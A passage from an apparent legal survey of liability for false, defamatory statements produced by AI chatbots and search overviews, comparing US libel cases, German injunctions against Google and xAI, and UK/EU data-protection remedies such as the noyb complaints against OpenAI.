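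In October 2026 he added newer outputs, including one from 27 September that described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says that he first complained in May 2025 and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI, but that false statements continued for seventeen months. If he can prove this, he will have better evidence of what Google knew than Walters had against OpenAI. The amended complaint is inconsistent about money. Its first page gives a figure of $2.5 million, but it later asks for general damages of "$250.000.000", apparently $250 million.

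Wolf River Electric, a solar energy company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 for at least $110 million. It says it lost customers after a Google AI overview wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Unlike Walters, the company can point to customers who cancelled contracts, and it needs to prove only negligence unless the court finds it to be a public figure. Its case is therefore a better test of whether an AI company took reasonable care. No ruling on the merits was publicly known by December 2026.

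Two earlier claims ended without a court ruling on liability. Jeffrey Battle sued Microsoft in Maryland in 2023 after its Bing search engine combined information about him with information about a terrorist who shares his name. In October 2024 a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over statements by its AI about the Capitol riot. They settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that the Meta case seems to have involved a different model and largely different hallucinations from the Google case. Searches in December 2026 found no American court that had awarded damages for a libel generated by a language model.

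### Where a company can be at fault

Nobody at an AI company wrote or approved the sentence its model produced, so a claimant has to argue that the company was at fault in designing the product, releasing it, or responding to a complaint.

Volokh's article on "large libel models" compares the design argument with product liability. A company might be negligent if it failed to add a feasible safeguard, such as checking that a quotation exists before displaying it. Nina Brown, who teaches communications law at Syracuse University, goes further in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023). She considers product liability a better basis for these claims than libel law because it focuses on whether the product's design was unreasonably unsafe, rather than on the publisher's state of mind. The accountant could then investigate what the company tested and what it left out.

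American courts often judge a precaution by comparing its burden with the harm it would prevent. The filter in the earlier example blocked 90 false accusations a day and 495 true ones. Ignoring the expense of running it, the filter is worthwhile only if blocking a false accusation does more than 5.5 times as much good as blocking a true one does harm. A jury might readily decide that it does for private accountants but not for ministers, so a company could be careless not to filter answers about accountants but reasonable not to filter answers about ministers.

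The decision to release a model is harder to criticise. Lidsky and Daves call hallucinations "inevitable errors", and if some are unavoidable even with good design, one false output does not show that anyone was careless. Cason rejected Walters's argument for much the same reason. But she was considering a company that knew mistakes were possible, as they are with most products. If a company's tests showed a false accusation in one of every five background checks and it sold the tool to employers anyway, it would know how often the tool failed and who would probably suffer. The decision to sell could then be negligent even though no one foresaw the particular victim.

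A public figure must prove actual malice, and the most promising argument is that the company failed to act after being notified of the falsehood. Discussing the claim against Google in The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh looks for actual malice in the company's conduct after a complaint rather than in the model, which has no state of mind. Staff who know that an output is false cannot plead ignorance if they let the product repeat it. Adams accepted a version of this argument when she held that the letters to Google might support an inference of actual malice.

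Notice is more useful against a chatbot than against a printed newspaper. Courts assess a publisher's state of mind at the moment of publication, so a complaint about yesterday's edition cannot show what the editor knew when it went to press. With a chatbot, each answer is a new publication. The accountant could not use her complaint to prove fault in earlier answers, but the company would already know about the false conviction if a later answer repeated it.

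How far a complaint helps to prove fault depends on what it contains. If the accountant's complaint includes a link, the exact output and a certificate that she has no criminal record, the staff who read it have good reason to know the output is false. The man accused of harassment can send only his denial. American courts do not treat a denial as proof of actual malice, since guilty people also deny accusations, and the operator can honestly say it still does not know whether the accusation is true. So the man's difficulty in proving falsity also weakens his evidence of fault.

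A company that tries to correct a hallucination and fails is in a different position from one that does nothing. If the model repeats the statement once after a serious effort to fix it, that may show only that the fix was poor. A private claimant might still win by proving that the effort was negligent, but a public figure would need clear and convincing evidence that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A reasonable attempt at correction would tend to contradict that.

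John Goldberg, a Harvard law professor, agrees with much of Volokh's analysis but expects claimants to struggle even when they can prove fault. Volokh reproduces his reply in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. Goldberg thinks a private individual who lost a job because an employer's query produced a hallucination would have a strong claim. He thinks someone who knows that a certain question produces a libel, but not who has asked it, would have trouble proving causation and damages. He also expects prominent disclaimers to make some judges and juries sceptical on both points, though he accepts that disclaimers do not defeat liability outright. Volokh worries about too much liability, but Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little, partly because Congress might protect the industry by statute, as it did in 1996.

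All these arguments depend on the company having human staff. Claims Journal (2026) reports that, less than two weeks before the *Starbuck* ruling, Delaware officials presented a plan to give legal personality to firms that run autonomously. If such a firm had no staff who read complaints, a public figure could not show that any responsible person knew of the falsehood. A legislature that creates these firms would need to decide whose knowledge counts as the firm's.

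### If only the burden on falsity were English

Requiring defendants to prove truth, while keeping fault and every other American rule the same, would probably have made little difference in these cases. Walters would still have lost, because none of Cason's three grounds concerned falsity. Starbuck's claims would still have survived Google's motion, because Google did not contend that the outputs were true. The remaining claim in *Keene* survived because of a dispute over disclaimers. *Battle* would still have gone to arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use. In Wolf River Electric's case, the burden of proof should matter little, because official records should show whether Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company.

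The burden of proof could matter to a small part of Keene's amended claim. Court records will show that he is not serving life for murder. But he has a drug conviction, and whether "kingpin" is substantially true of him may depend on incomplete evidence about a drug business from the 1990s. If that evidence is evenly balanced, he loses on that statement under *Hepps*, whereas Google would lose under the English rule. He would still have to prove actual malice in either case.

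The change would have mattered most to Hepps. Pennsylvania's highest court had ordered a new trial at which the newspaper would have had to prove that he had links to organised crime, and he might have won. Unlike most known claims over language models, his claim depended on an accusation that was hard to prove or disprove.

Changing the fault rule instead would affect several of these cases. Under strict liability, Google could not have argued that Starbuck had failed to allege actual malice, and Keene would not need to prove what Google knew. Cason's second ground would not have applied to Walters, but he would still have lost because Riehl did not believe the output and Walters had suffered no damage.

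The hundred disputed statements from the earlier example show how the two rules interact. The evidence proves 50 of them false and 20 true, and leaves 30 uncertain. Suppose that the operators were at fault in a fifth of the cases in each group, and that claimants can prove this where it is so. If truth and fault are the only issues, the number of successful claims is:

| | Claimant must prove falsity | Operator must prove truth |
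|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove fault | 10 | 16 |
| Strict liability | 50 | 80 |

If American law required the defendant to prove truth, as English law does, but still required fault, six more of the 100 claims would succeed and 84 would still fail. Stevens defended this combination. Removing only the fault requirement would add 40 successful claims.

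## German law, where the operator answers for the output without fault

German courts have issued injunctions over false statements generated by AI products from Google and xAI. A claimant who wants only to stop a statement does not have to show that the company was careless, and the company normally has to prove that a damaging allegation is true. To get damages, however, a claimant usually has to prove fault.

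### Injunctions under the Civil Code

The claim for an injunction combines two sections of the German Civil Code. Section 823 protects certain rights against unlawful injury, and courts have held that these include a general right of personality, which covers reputation. Companies and associations have a narrower version of this right. Section 1004 lets property owners demand that others stop interfering with their property, and courts apply it by analogy to reputation. Damages under section 823 require intention or negligence, but the injunction requires neither.

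German lawyers call the defendant an interferer (*Störer*). The Munich Regional Court I described two kinds in its judgment against Google, LG München I (2026). A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes and that it had the legal power to prevent. A newspaper that prints a false story is a direct interferer, while a search engine that links to the story is normally an indirect one. The search engine has to act only after a specific complaint about an infringement that is obvious at first sight. This rule protects the search engine better than English law protects a distributor, which can lose its defence after a complaint that the words are arguably defamatory.

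A company can also become a direct interferer by adopting someone else's words. This happens if a reasonable user would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told lower courts to be cautious about reaching that conclusion.

### How section 186 moves the burden of proof

A claimant in a German civil case normally has to prove the facts that support the claim, which would include the falsity of a statement. For damaging allegations, however, the courts borrow a different rule from criminal law. Section 186 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to assert or spread a fact that could disparage another person, unless the fact is demonstrably true. The speaker is therefore not protected if the evidence leaves the truth uncertain. LG München I applied the same principle to Google, along with section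 187, which covers allegations the speaker knows to be false.

This is very close to the English presumption of falsity. Under both systems, the operator in the disputed accusation case loses on the issue of truth because nobody can establish what happened. Both also require the claimant to prove falsity when the statement does not damage anyone's reputation. In England that claimant would have to sue for malicious falsehood and also prove malice, which German law does not require for an injunction.

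At a full German trial, the standard of proof is higher than the English balance of probabilities. The judge must be convinced that the allegation is true, with a certainty that leaves no reasonable doubt in practice. If the evidence made the bribery allegation 70 per cent likely, an English operator would prove truth, but a German one probably would not. In urgent German proceedings, the parties need only show that a fact is more likely than not, and can do so with sworn statements. The Munich and Hamburg courts decided their cases on this lower standard.

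Germany also has a counterpart to the English public interest defence in section 193 of the Criminal Code, which protects statements made in pursuit of legitimate interests. On a matter of serious public concern, a court may refuse to forbid an allegation that nobody can prove or disprove, if the speaker researched it carefully beforehand. An AI operator would struggle to meet this condition for the same reason as in England. LG München I remarked that Google had not shown that it or its model had checked the allegations at all.

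### The overviews about two Munich publishers

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with 12 brands and a related company that mainly publishes books and magazines about technology and history. The publishing house runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When users typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam".

On 20 January 2026 this search produced an AI overview, which LG München I (2026) reproduces. It began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and connected it with unrelated companies. It also claimed that the shop trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, withheld digital content they had bought, ignored their letters, and changed its name to avoid being traced. The overview advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consult a specialist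 lawyer. Six days later, the same search produced a different text, which added a claim about unexpected bills after telephone calls that many customers could not remember. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned another business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and demanded a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements. They also emailed the letter, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address. It referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same allegations. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

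Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because its search engine automatically displayed information from other people's websites without adopting it as its own. It said no infringement was obvious from the complaints, because it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies, and the publishers had not explained why the remaining allegations were false. It also produced customer reviews and forum posts containing complaints about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name. Google said the overviews no longer contained the disputed text, so there was no danger of repetition and no urgency.

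### Why the court treated the words as Google's own

On 28 May 2026 LG München I granted most of the injunction. It reasoned that the overviews did much more than list search results. They answered the user's question with "Yes", summarised the supposed scam, listed its typical features and recommended what to do, in a structure that none of the linked pages had. Google had introduced the model and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

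The court gave most weight to claims that appeared in none of the sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies, so only Google could have made that statement. This reasoning would not apply to an overview that accurately paraphrased one forum post. But the court also held Google responsible for allegations that may have come from customer reviews, because the model had put them in words the reviews did not contain.

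Google relied on a 2018 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice had excused search engines from checking the pages they find. The court considered search engines essential for using the internet, and thought a general duty to check every page could put them out of business. It also noted that search engines usually have no contact with the authors and so cannot investigate what they wrote. LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI overviews, because people can find their way around the internet with a list of links, and Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence.

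A 2013 ruling on autocomplete was closer, since the suggested words come from Google's own software. The Federal Court of Justice had held Google responsible for them in principle, but only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich court distinguished that ruling because a suggested search term only helps the user ask a question, whereas the overview gives an answer. A user who sees "scam" suggested after a shop's name may wonder why others have searched for it, but a "Yes" followed by a list of fraudulent practices leaves much less room for doubt.

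The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. German courts hold publishers liable for a false statement on a magazine cover if it makes sense by itself, even though a careful reader could turn to the article inside. The overviews also made sense by themselves and carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. The Georgia judge in *Walters* gave far more weight to the reader's caution.

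A court can normally order a direct interferer to stop even if nobody has first notified it of the infringement. LG München I nevertheless left open whether an operator must check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained by email and through the form. It therefore remains uncertain whether a German court would issue an injunction over an output that nobody had complained about, though this has limited practical effect because German claimants usually send a warning letter before they go to court. The court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious infringements, because that would have left the publishers without a remedy. They could not sue the linked websites over statements those sites had never made, and Google could have kept displaying any falsehood that took some effort to detect.

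The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, did not protect Google either. The Act protects companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information supplied by their users. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it removes the content promptly after learning of it. The court held that Google had gone beyond hosting, because the overview was its own content. Article 6 also allows national courts to order a host to end an infringement, so the Act would not necessarily have prevented an injunction even if a user had written the text.

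### Proof, opinion and the refused requests

The burden of proof made no difference to the claim that the publishers were connected with the other companies, because the publishers denied it in a sworn statement and Google offered no specific evidence to the contrary.

Four other allegations did depend on the burden of proof: that the publishers demanded payment twice, withheld paid content, could not be reached, and changed names to avoid being traced. LG München I held that these could seriously damage a business, so Google had to show they were true. Google lost because it had only reviews by unknown users, which did not establish the facts. Some of the reviewers may have been describing real experiences, in which case the injunction stops Google from repeating accurate complaints in these overviews.

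The publishers lost on the allegation that they worked with a particular debt collection company. The court held that this allegation did not damage their business reputation enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The publishers therefore had to show it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it.

The court also refused to forbid the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. It found that neither overview contained these words and treated them as a conclusion readers might draw for themselves. This seems to be a mistake, because the first overview, as reproduced in LG München I, ends by warning readers about a "known scam" that does exactly those things. Strictly, that warning describes the scam rather than the company, but the court did not rely on that distinction.

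The court classified two further statements as opinions: that the publishers were known for dubious practices and that they lured customers into subscription traps. German law strongly protects opinions, even harsh or unreasonable ones, but the judges found that these rested on false or unsupported facts. They also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because an algorithm had produced the text and it did not express anybody's conviction. An English operator that relied on the defence of honest opinion would face both problems.

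The court granted the injunction even though Google had changed the overviews, because Google had not given a binding promise and could not rule out that its model would generate the same statements again. The court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach and did not restrict the order to Germany. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). No ruling on an appeal was publicly known by December 2026.

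### A contrary ruling from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court took a very different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI overviews and chatbot-style answers in Google's search engine that listed cheap imitations of its scents. Its claims under EU trade mark law and unfair competition law both failed.

The Berlin judges held that an ordinary user recognises an AI overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They said this would be true even if the overview did not refer to its sources. They also found that Google did not control the content, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the user's question.

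The conflict comes partly from the different legal tests. The perfume company had to show that Google used the trade marks in its own commercial communication, a narrower issue than responsibility for a false allegation. The company also did not complain that the overviews misreported their sources. The Berlin court's description fits an accurate summary reasonably well, but it cannot explain a connection that no website had alleged between two companies.

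The two courts still disagree about how ordinary users understand an overview, a question that also matters in libel. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the protections for search engines apply only to a limited extent, if at all, once users understand an output as the provider's own statement. A court that followed the Berlin court on this point could treat Google as an indirect interferer whenever an overview accurately reflected its sources.

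### Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm

Other German courts have considered AI outputs under several areas of law:

| Court and date | Legal basis | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Competition law on dominant companies | Claim against Google dismissed | Interim proceedings |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Right of personality | Injunction against xAI | Interim order |
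| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Injunction against a cosmetic clinic | Full judgment, appeal allowed |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Right of personality | Injunction against Google on most points | Interim judgment, appeal announced |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Trade marks and unfair competition | Claim against Google dismissed | Interim proceedings |

The Hamburg case is the closest to the Munich case. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. The court held in LG Hamburg (2025) that the claim was disparaging in its context, so xAI had to show it was true. xAI had the chance to respond but offered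 nothing on this point, and the court treated the claim as false.

The Hamburg judges gave only brief reasons for holding xAI responsible. They found that xAI had at least adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on an account it operated. They also thought that users would take the statements as fact, particularly because Grok described its answers as based on facts. An English court might have accepted this reasoning and still rejected the claim, because Campact would have needed to show that a report of public funding had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to its reputation. xAI could still contest the order, and the main proceedings were pending when heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported on the case.

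The Frankfurt case concerned a medical procedure, not anyone's reputation. A group of doctors used competition law to challenge an AI overview on penis enlargement, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. The court dismissed the application because it found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports. It accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominance in search. That reasoning could help a clinic that loses visitors to a misleading summary, but it would be of little use to someone a chatbot accuses of a crime.

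In Hamm, a consumer association sued a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot had described its two directors, who were doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither held. The false statement flattered them, so the case was about misleading customers. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that another firm had built it using only accurate text from the clinic's website. The court still attributed the answers to the clinic. After the complaint, the clinic had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter, which persuaded the judges that it had enough control over the chatbot.

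The Hamm judges added that the clinic would have lost even under a rule based on reasonable precautions, because patients were bound to ask about its doctors' qualifications and the clinic could have prevented the false answer before launch. That reasoning would not easily apply to the invented conviction, because the operator of a general chatbot cannot prepare for questions about every accountant the way a clinic can for questions about the doctors it employs. The court left open whether a leading question from the user would change the result.

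The Hamm judgment is not final, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Even if that court upholds the judgment, its ruling will concern unfair competition and may not decide who is responsible for a damaging statement about a stranger. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm decisions as converging on the operator's responsibility. That is a fair summary of their direction, but it leaves out Berlin, and only the Munich and Hamburg courts applied the law that protects reputation.

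### What an injunction leaves out

The Munich and Hamburg decisions came from regional courts in urgent proceedings, and fuller evidence could change the outcome. English courts rarely grant an injunction before a libel trial if the defendant intends to prove the statement true, so a claimant can often stop a false output much sooner in Germany than in England.

The claimants in both cases were organisations. An individual should usually find it at least as easy to get an injunction, because a person's right of personality also draws on the constitutional protection of human dignity. Individuals can also bring data protection claims, which the Munich publishers could not do.

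None of the successful claimants received damages for harm to reputation. If the accountant lost her job over the invented conviction, she could get an injunction without proving fault, but compensation would normally require proof that the operator was at least negligent. German courts award money for distress alone only when the infringement is serious and other remedies are not enough. A careful operator may therefore have to block the statement but not compensate her for the harm already done, whereas English strict liability would also give her damages.

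Fault can matter again if the operator breaches the injunction. The Hamm order expressly threatens fines only for culpable breaches, a condition German courts generally apply to such fines. In the earlier example, a correction reduced false answers about the accountant from 100 a year to two. An operator that had taken every reasonable step might avoid a fine for those two, but one that had merely deleted the original answer from its logs would not.

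In the earlier example of a hundred disputed statements, the number of successful claims depends heavily on the remedy. Suppose that all the statements are serious enough for section 186 to apply, that the operators are direct interferers, and that the same burden of proof governs damages. Claimants could obtain injunctions in 80 cases, because the evidence proves only 20 statements true. If operators were at fault in a fifth of those cases, only 16 claimants could also recover damages.

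For the man accused of harassing a colleague, the outcome depends on what kind of interferer the operator is. If the court treats the overview as the operator's own statement, the operator must prove the harassment. It cannot, so it must stop repeating the accusation. If the court treats the overview as a search result, the operator has to respond only to an obvious infringement. The accusation would then stay online on the same evidence, because the man's denial does not make an infringement obvious.

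A powerful person who took bribes could use the Munich approach to suppress a true statement about them. A newspaper that had investigated the bribes might resist an injunction by showing that its research was careful, but the operator of a general chatbot would have no research of its own to show.

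## Data protection law and the duty of accuracy

People in the UK and the EU can also challenge a false output under data protection law, without having to show that it damaged their reputation or that anyone else read it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both protect personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable living person. This information can be false, so an untrue statement that a named accountant went to prison is still her personal data.

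Most of the duties fall on the controller, the company or person that decides why and how to process the data. A chatbot's operator will normally be the controller for the chatbot's answers, and the model's developer will normally be the controller for its training. Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for its purposes. Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to show that it complies.

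### Who has to prove what

A complainant could argue, with some support from the wording, that Article 5(2) works like the English presumption of falsity, so that an operator breaks the law whenever it cannot show that a statement is accurate. But the EU's Court of Justice required more of complainants in *TU and RE v Google* (2022), where two investment managers wanted Google to remove links to articles that they said contained false claims about their business. The court held that the managers had to show that a significant part of the content was manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they could reasonably obtain. Google did not have to investigate for them. The case concerned links to other people's articles, so a court might expect more from a company whose own model generated the words.

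The company more clearly has the burden of proving that it took care. In December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a controller facing a claim for compensation must prove that its security measures were appropriate. A week later it held that the law presumes the controller is at fault unless the controller proves otherwise. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a ChatGPT taskforce set up by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's regulators, similarly said in 2024 that the controller must prove that its protective measures work. EU judgments given since the end of 2020 do not bind English courts, but the courts may take them into account.

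Under data protection law, the complainant probably has to show that the statement is inaccurate, and the company then has to show that it was careful. This is almost the reverse of English libel law, where the defendant must prove that the statement is true and cannot rely on care alone as a defence.

In the earlier example of a hundred disputed statements, the evidence proves 50 false, and operators were careful in 40 of those cases. All 50 people could demand a correction. If the careful operators can prove their care in 30 cases, the remaining 20 of the 50 people could also get compensation, assuming they suffered some damage. Only 10 could get it if claimants had to prove fault, and all 50 could under strict liability.

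English courts have already applied the accuracy duty to damaging allegations. *Aven v Orbis* (2020) concerned a dossier on Russia and Donald Trump that the former British intelligence officer Christopher Steele had compiled. It alleged that two Russian businessmen had used an intermediary to deliver illicit cash to Vladimir Putin. Warby, then a High Court judge, found that Steele's firm had not done enough to verify this allegation and awarded each man £18,000. A chatbot that answers from training alone does not verify the particular allegation, so its operator would have to rely on how carefully it had designed and tested the whole system.

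### Correction, erasure and compensation

Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some circumstances, but not where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A company normally has a month to respond to a request and usually cannot charge for it. Under Article 18, someone who disputes a statement can also ask the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks. The man accused of harassing a colleague might use this right to have the accusation temporarily removed from an AI overview. If the checks were inconclusive, he would probably fail to show that the accusation was inaccurate.

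Article 82 provides compensation for financial loss and distress. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must prove they suffered some damage, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. The Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion about English law in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a case about police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses. The accountant could therefore claim for well-founded anxiety without proving serious harm to her reputation, but a court might award her very little.

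People can also ask a company under Article 15 what data it holds about them. In principle, this could help someone who does not know what a chatbot has told other users about her, although the company may withhold material to protect those users. The company may also be able to find very little. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a Dutch complainant's attempt to find out what OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index linking its training text to particular people. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but found no instance of the complainant's. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. The regulator asked the complainant whether this was satisfactory, received no reply, and treated the complaint as settled.

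### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could block the date only by blocking everything about him.

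A wrong birthday is rarely defamatory, so Schrems could not have sued for libel. In a passage quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the EDPB's taskforce observed the same response from OpenAI more generally, with the company suggesting erasure when correction is too difficult technically. OpenAI probably had other options, such as a filter that looks for a date of birth beside Schrems's name, though some wordings might get past it.

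Conciliation failed and the Austrian regulator passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

The second complaint concerned a much graver error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer, which noyb (2025) reproduced in its complaint, described him as a man sentenced to 21 years for murdering two of his sons and attempting to murder the third. It gave the two boys' ages as 7 and 10 and placed their deaths in a pond near Trondheim in December 2020. Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap was close to the real one.

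Holmen was the only known reader of that answer, so he could not have shown publication in an English libel claim. He worried about what would happen if others saw it, and told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). When he complained to OpenAI, it sent what noyb called a template answer. Noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine.

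By then ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb accepted in its complaint that this might make the story less likely to reappear. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that noyb was still concerned that the false data might remain inside the model. Noyb had also tried to keep the case in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office mainly employed sales staff, but Ireland took the lead. Noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

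Italy's regulator acted faster, temporarily stopping OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023 and fining the company €15 million in November 2024. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that the regulator thought the accuracy breach was still continuing when Ireland became the lead regulator in February 2024, so it sent that part of the case to Ireland and based the fine on other breaches. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the Italian regulator should have transferred the entire case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

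The UK is outside this system, so a British complainant can go straight to the UK regulator.

### Does the model contain personal data?

A company can block an output without changing the model that produced it. Whether it must also change the model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that language models do not, because they hold fragments of words and abstract numbers that reflect patterns in language, not information about individuals. On this view, people can exercise their rights over what a chatbot displays, but not over the model behind it.

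Binns and Edwards reject this. They point out that some models represent a surname such as "Müller" as a single token and calculate its role in a sentence from the surrounding words, which often identify a particular Müller. Turning text into numbers does not remove the information, just as an encrypted file remains personal data in the hands of a company with the key. A model that associates the winner of the 2008 US presidential election with "Obama" has learned a pattern in language that is also a fact about a person.

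They concede that the commissioner may be right about people with no online presence. If a model outputs that Mia Müller has lied only because it associates the names "Mia" and "Müller" with liars, they think the sentence may refer to nobody. This seems too generous to the company if the user has named Mia Müller's employer and home town. Even if the model has learned nothing about her, the user will apply the answer to her, so the answer should count as her personal data.

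In December 2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and left regulators to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through questions, is insignificant. A model that readily outputs a politician's biography would have difficulty meeting this test.

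The invented conviction is harder to erase from the model, because the model may contain no record of it. A regulator could still order the company to prevent the false answer.

### What regulators expect of the output

In 2024, the EDPB's taskforce rejected a defence that companies might raise, that a language model only predicts likely words and that they never promised accuracy. It noted that users are likely to treat ChatGPT's answers as fact, and that warnings help them but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*. The Georgia judgment in *Walters* was more favourable to disclaimers.

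The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, apply the duty to outputs as well as training data. If a developer expects its model to produce personal data, the model should comply with the accuracy principle. The draft recommends collecting data from reliable sources such as official registers, recording the date, and checking random samples for errors. These steps would reduce mistakes copied from unreliable websites, but would do little about claims the model invents, such as the accountant's conviction.

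The draft also acknowledges that a developer may be unable to tell whose data a huge collection contains, which makes it unclear how to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB still insists that the developer do so, without explaining how a company could prove the accuracy of data it cannot find.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office gave more weight to purpose in its 2024 consultation on accuracy in generative AI. It considered that a model helping game designers invent storylines need not be factually accurate, whereas one summarising customers' complaints must be. It also said that developers should tell the businesses using their models how reliable the outputs are, and discourage unsuitable uses. Under this approach, a company that promotes its chatbot for looking things up could hardly defend its output about the accountant's conviction as creative writing. A developer that released a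 model only for fiction would have a stronger argument, provided it took reasonable steps to stop people from using it for background checks.

### The Russmedia judgment

Operators cannot rely on the protections for internet hosts either. The Court of Justice considered those protections in *Russmedia*, a judgment of 2 December 2025 on the status and liability of hosting providers (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian website, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

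The court held that the website's operator was a controller along with the advertiser, and could not rely on the hosting rules to avoid its duties under the GDPR. The operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and refuse them unless the advertiser was the person described, had that person's explicit consent, or had another lawful basis. The information about the woman's sex life was sensitive data even though it was false.

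If a website can be a controller for an advertisement that a stranger wrote, the operator of a chatbot has little prospect of denying responsibility for an answer its own model generated. The duty to check in advance is harder to apply to chatbots, because a website can hold an advertisement until it has checked who placed it, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds. The court was also concerned with special categories of data, such as health and sex life, and the GDPR covers criminal convictions in a separate article. *Russmedia* is therefore more relevant to a false claim about somebody's sex life than to the invented fraud conviction.

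### Comparison with libel

Binns's own case shows how defamation and data protection law differ. The website's false quotation hardly damaged his reputation, but under data protection law he could show that he worked at Oxford, not Cambridge, and ask for a correction. Binns and Edwards think someone in his position would care more about what ChatGPT tells strangers in future than about a small award of damages. They think data protection law may suit ordinary people better, partly because a regulator can enforce it for them.

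| | English libel | UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Living people and companies | Living people |
| Readers | At least one besides the claimant | None needed |
| Threshold | Serious harm | None for correction; some damage for compensation |
| Truth | Defendant must prove it | Complainant probably has to show inaccuracy |
| Care | No defence by itself | Company can usually avoid compensation by proving it |
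| Time limit in court | One year | Usually six years |
| Cost | High, and the loser usually pays most of both sides' costs | Free complaint to the regulator; court claims still cost money |
| Main remedy | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Correction or erasure, sometimes compensation |

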